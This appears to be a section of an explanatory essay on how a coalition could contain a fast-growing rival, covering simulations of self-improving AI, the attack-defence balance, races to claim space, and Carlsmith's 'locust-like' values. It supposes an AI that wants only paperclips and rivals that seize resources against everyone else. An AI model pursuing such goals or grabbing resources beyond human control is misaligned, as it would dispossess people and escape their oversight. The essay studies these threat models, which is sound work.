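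Sytsma's results suggest that waiting for clear evidence could be a serious mistake if AI improves itself. In one set of simulations, the follower acted only when the leader's income was already five times its own. A strong package of measures, including limits on the leader's access to computing power, then kept the gap from reaching a hundredfold in only 12% of cases with self-improving AI, compared with 93% without it. Acting earlier raised the success rate with self-improving AI to about 25%. However, these leaders started near parity with the follower. A majority acting against a rival with 1% of resources would have a much larger advantage than any follower in the simulations.

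#### Attack and defence

A coalition that failed to stop the rival might still keep what it has. A rival that starts with 1% of the coalition's resources needs 6.6 doublings of that ratio to match the coalition. If defence is so much easier than attack that the rival needs ten times the coalition's resources to conquer it, the rival needs about 10 doublings. If attack is so much easier that a tenth of the coalition's resources is enough, the rival needs only 3.3.

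If the relative doubling time is one year, even this hundredfold difference in the balance between attack and defence shifts the date when the rival becomes dangerous by less than seven years. The shift is 33 years if the doubling time is five years. Strong defences therefore give useful extra time against a slow rival, but they help much against a very fast one only if they work almost regardless of the attacker's size. Nuclear weapons may already give some states such a defence, since a much richer attacker would still have a lot to lose.

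A successful defence would also not stop the rival from taking resources that nobody owns yet, the most important of which are in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a bloc that captured most of the rest would have far more energy than everyone on Earth combined.

Christiano thinks a delay of decades would hardly affect the resources that people could eventually use in space. Those resources will last for billions of years, and 30 years out of a billion is three parts in a hundred million. This is a good reason for humanity as a whole not to rush, but it doesn't help a coalition whose rival reaches the resources first and keeps them.

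Forethought describes two ways blocs might claim space. If each claims space in proportion to its economic power at the time, the race makes their current shares permanent. A rival that had temporarily grown to 90% of the world economy could lock in 90% of the solar system and never have to worry about others catching up. If the first bloc to arrive can take almost everything, a much smaller lead could be enough. Forethought considers this plausible but leaves it open. In either case, a coalition has to settle its differences before large-scale expansion into space begins, or at least agree by then on how to divide space, which it could do without deciding how anyone will use their part.

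#### Rivals that want growth for its own sake

Most rivals would have some reason to make a deal. In the 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If a race for the stars used up much of the resources both sides hoped to use, the AI could make fewer paperclips, so it would agree to slow down if everyone else did. The coalition could bargain with such a rival over limits on the race, or divide space with it.

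Carlsmith contrasts this with "locust-like" values. Actors with these values want to consume resources and expand as fast as possible, and have no further use for what they take. Such a rival might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. People who wanted to live in that galaxy could not copy this strategy without destroying what they were competing for, so the strategy-stealing assumption fails. Offering the rival something in exchange for stopping would not work either, because the burning is what it wants. It would also welcome an arms race, since it likes building weapons.

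A rival with slightly faster ships could gain much more time than a coalition loses through slow bargaining. The nearest large galaxy, Andromeda, is about 2.5 million light years away, so if ships travel close to the speed of light, one that makes the trip in 1% less time arrives about 25,000 years earlier. A coalition that bargained for a century would lose to such a rival by only slightly more than one that agreed at once.

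Whether burning more resources yields more speed depends on physics that nobody knows well yet. Some people who have thought about space expansion expect any advanced civilisation to reach nearly the highest possible speed, after which burning more would gain almost nothing. They also expect galaxies to be easy to defend. Carlsmith is surprised by how confident they are. A commenter on the talk puts the chance that defence has the advantage at about 80%, and estimates that leaving locust-like rivals alone would lose about 20% of the future's value. This in effect assumes that people keep nearly everything if defence is easier and lose nearly everything if it isn't.

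But easy defence helps whoever arrives first, and that might be the locusts. People could keep the galaxies they had already reached but couldn't take any that the locusts had reached first. The same commenter worries that a race to launch space probes could put people who want to reflect before launching at a disadvantage. In that case, time spent deliberating would matter even though defence was strong.

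Carlsmith acknowledges picking these values because they make strategy-stealing fail, and nobody is known to hold them in pure form. An owner who pursues growth today probably also wants comfort, admiration or a safe future for their children, so others could bargain with them. Carlsmith worries that competition may slowly favour those who care less about such things. A company that reinvests what other companies spend on their founders' ideals grows a little faster, and its successors may come to value only growth.

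As a remedy, Carlsmith considers preventing anyone from creating agents with such values, or stopping such agents from becoming powerful. Anyone able to create them could hold out, and enforcing a ban might require close surveillance and limits on reproduction, technology or space travel. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably need some control of this kind, but fears it could lead to tyranny or stagnation. Principals with different values would have good reason to bargain hard over who held such power, even while a rival grew.
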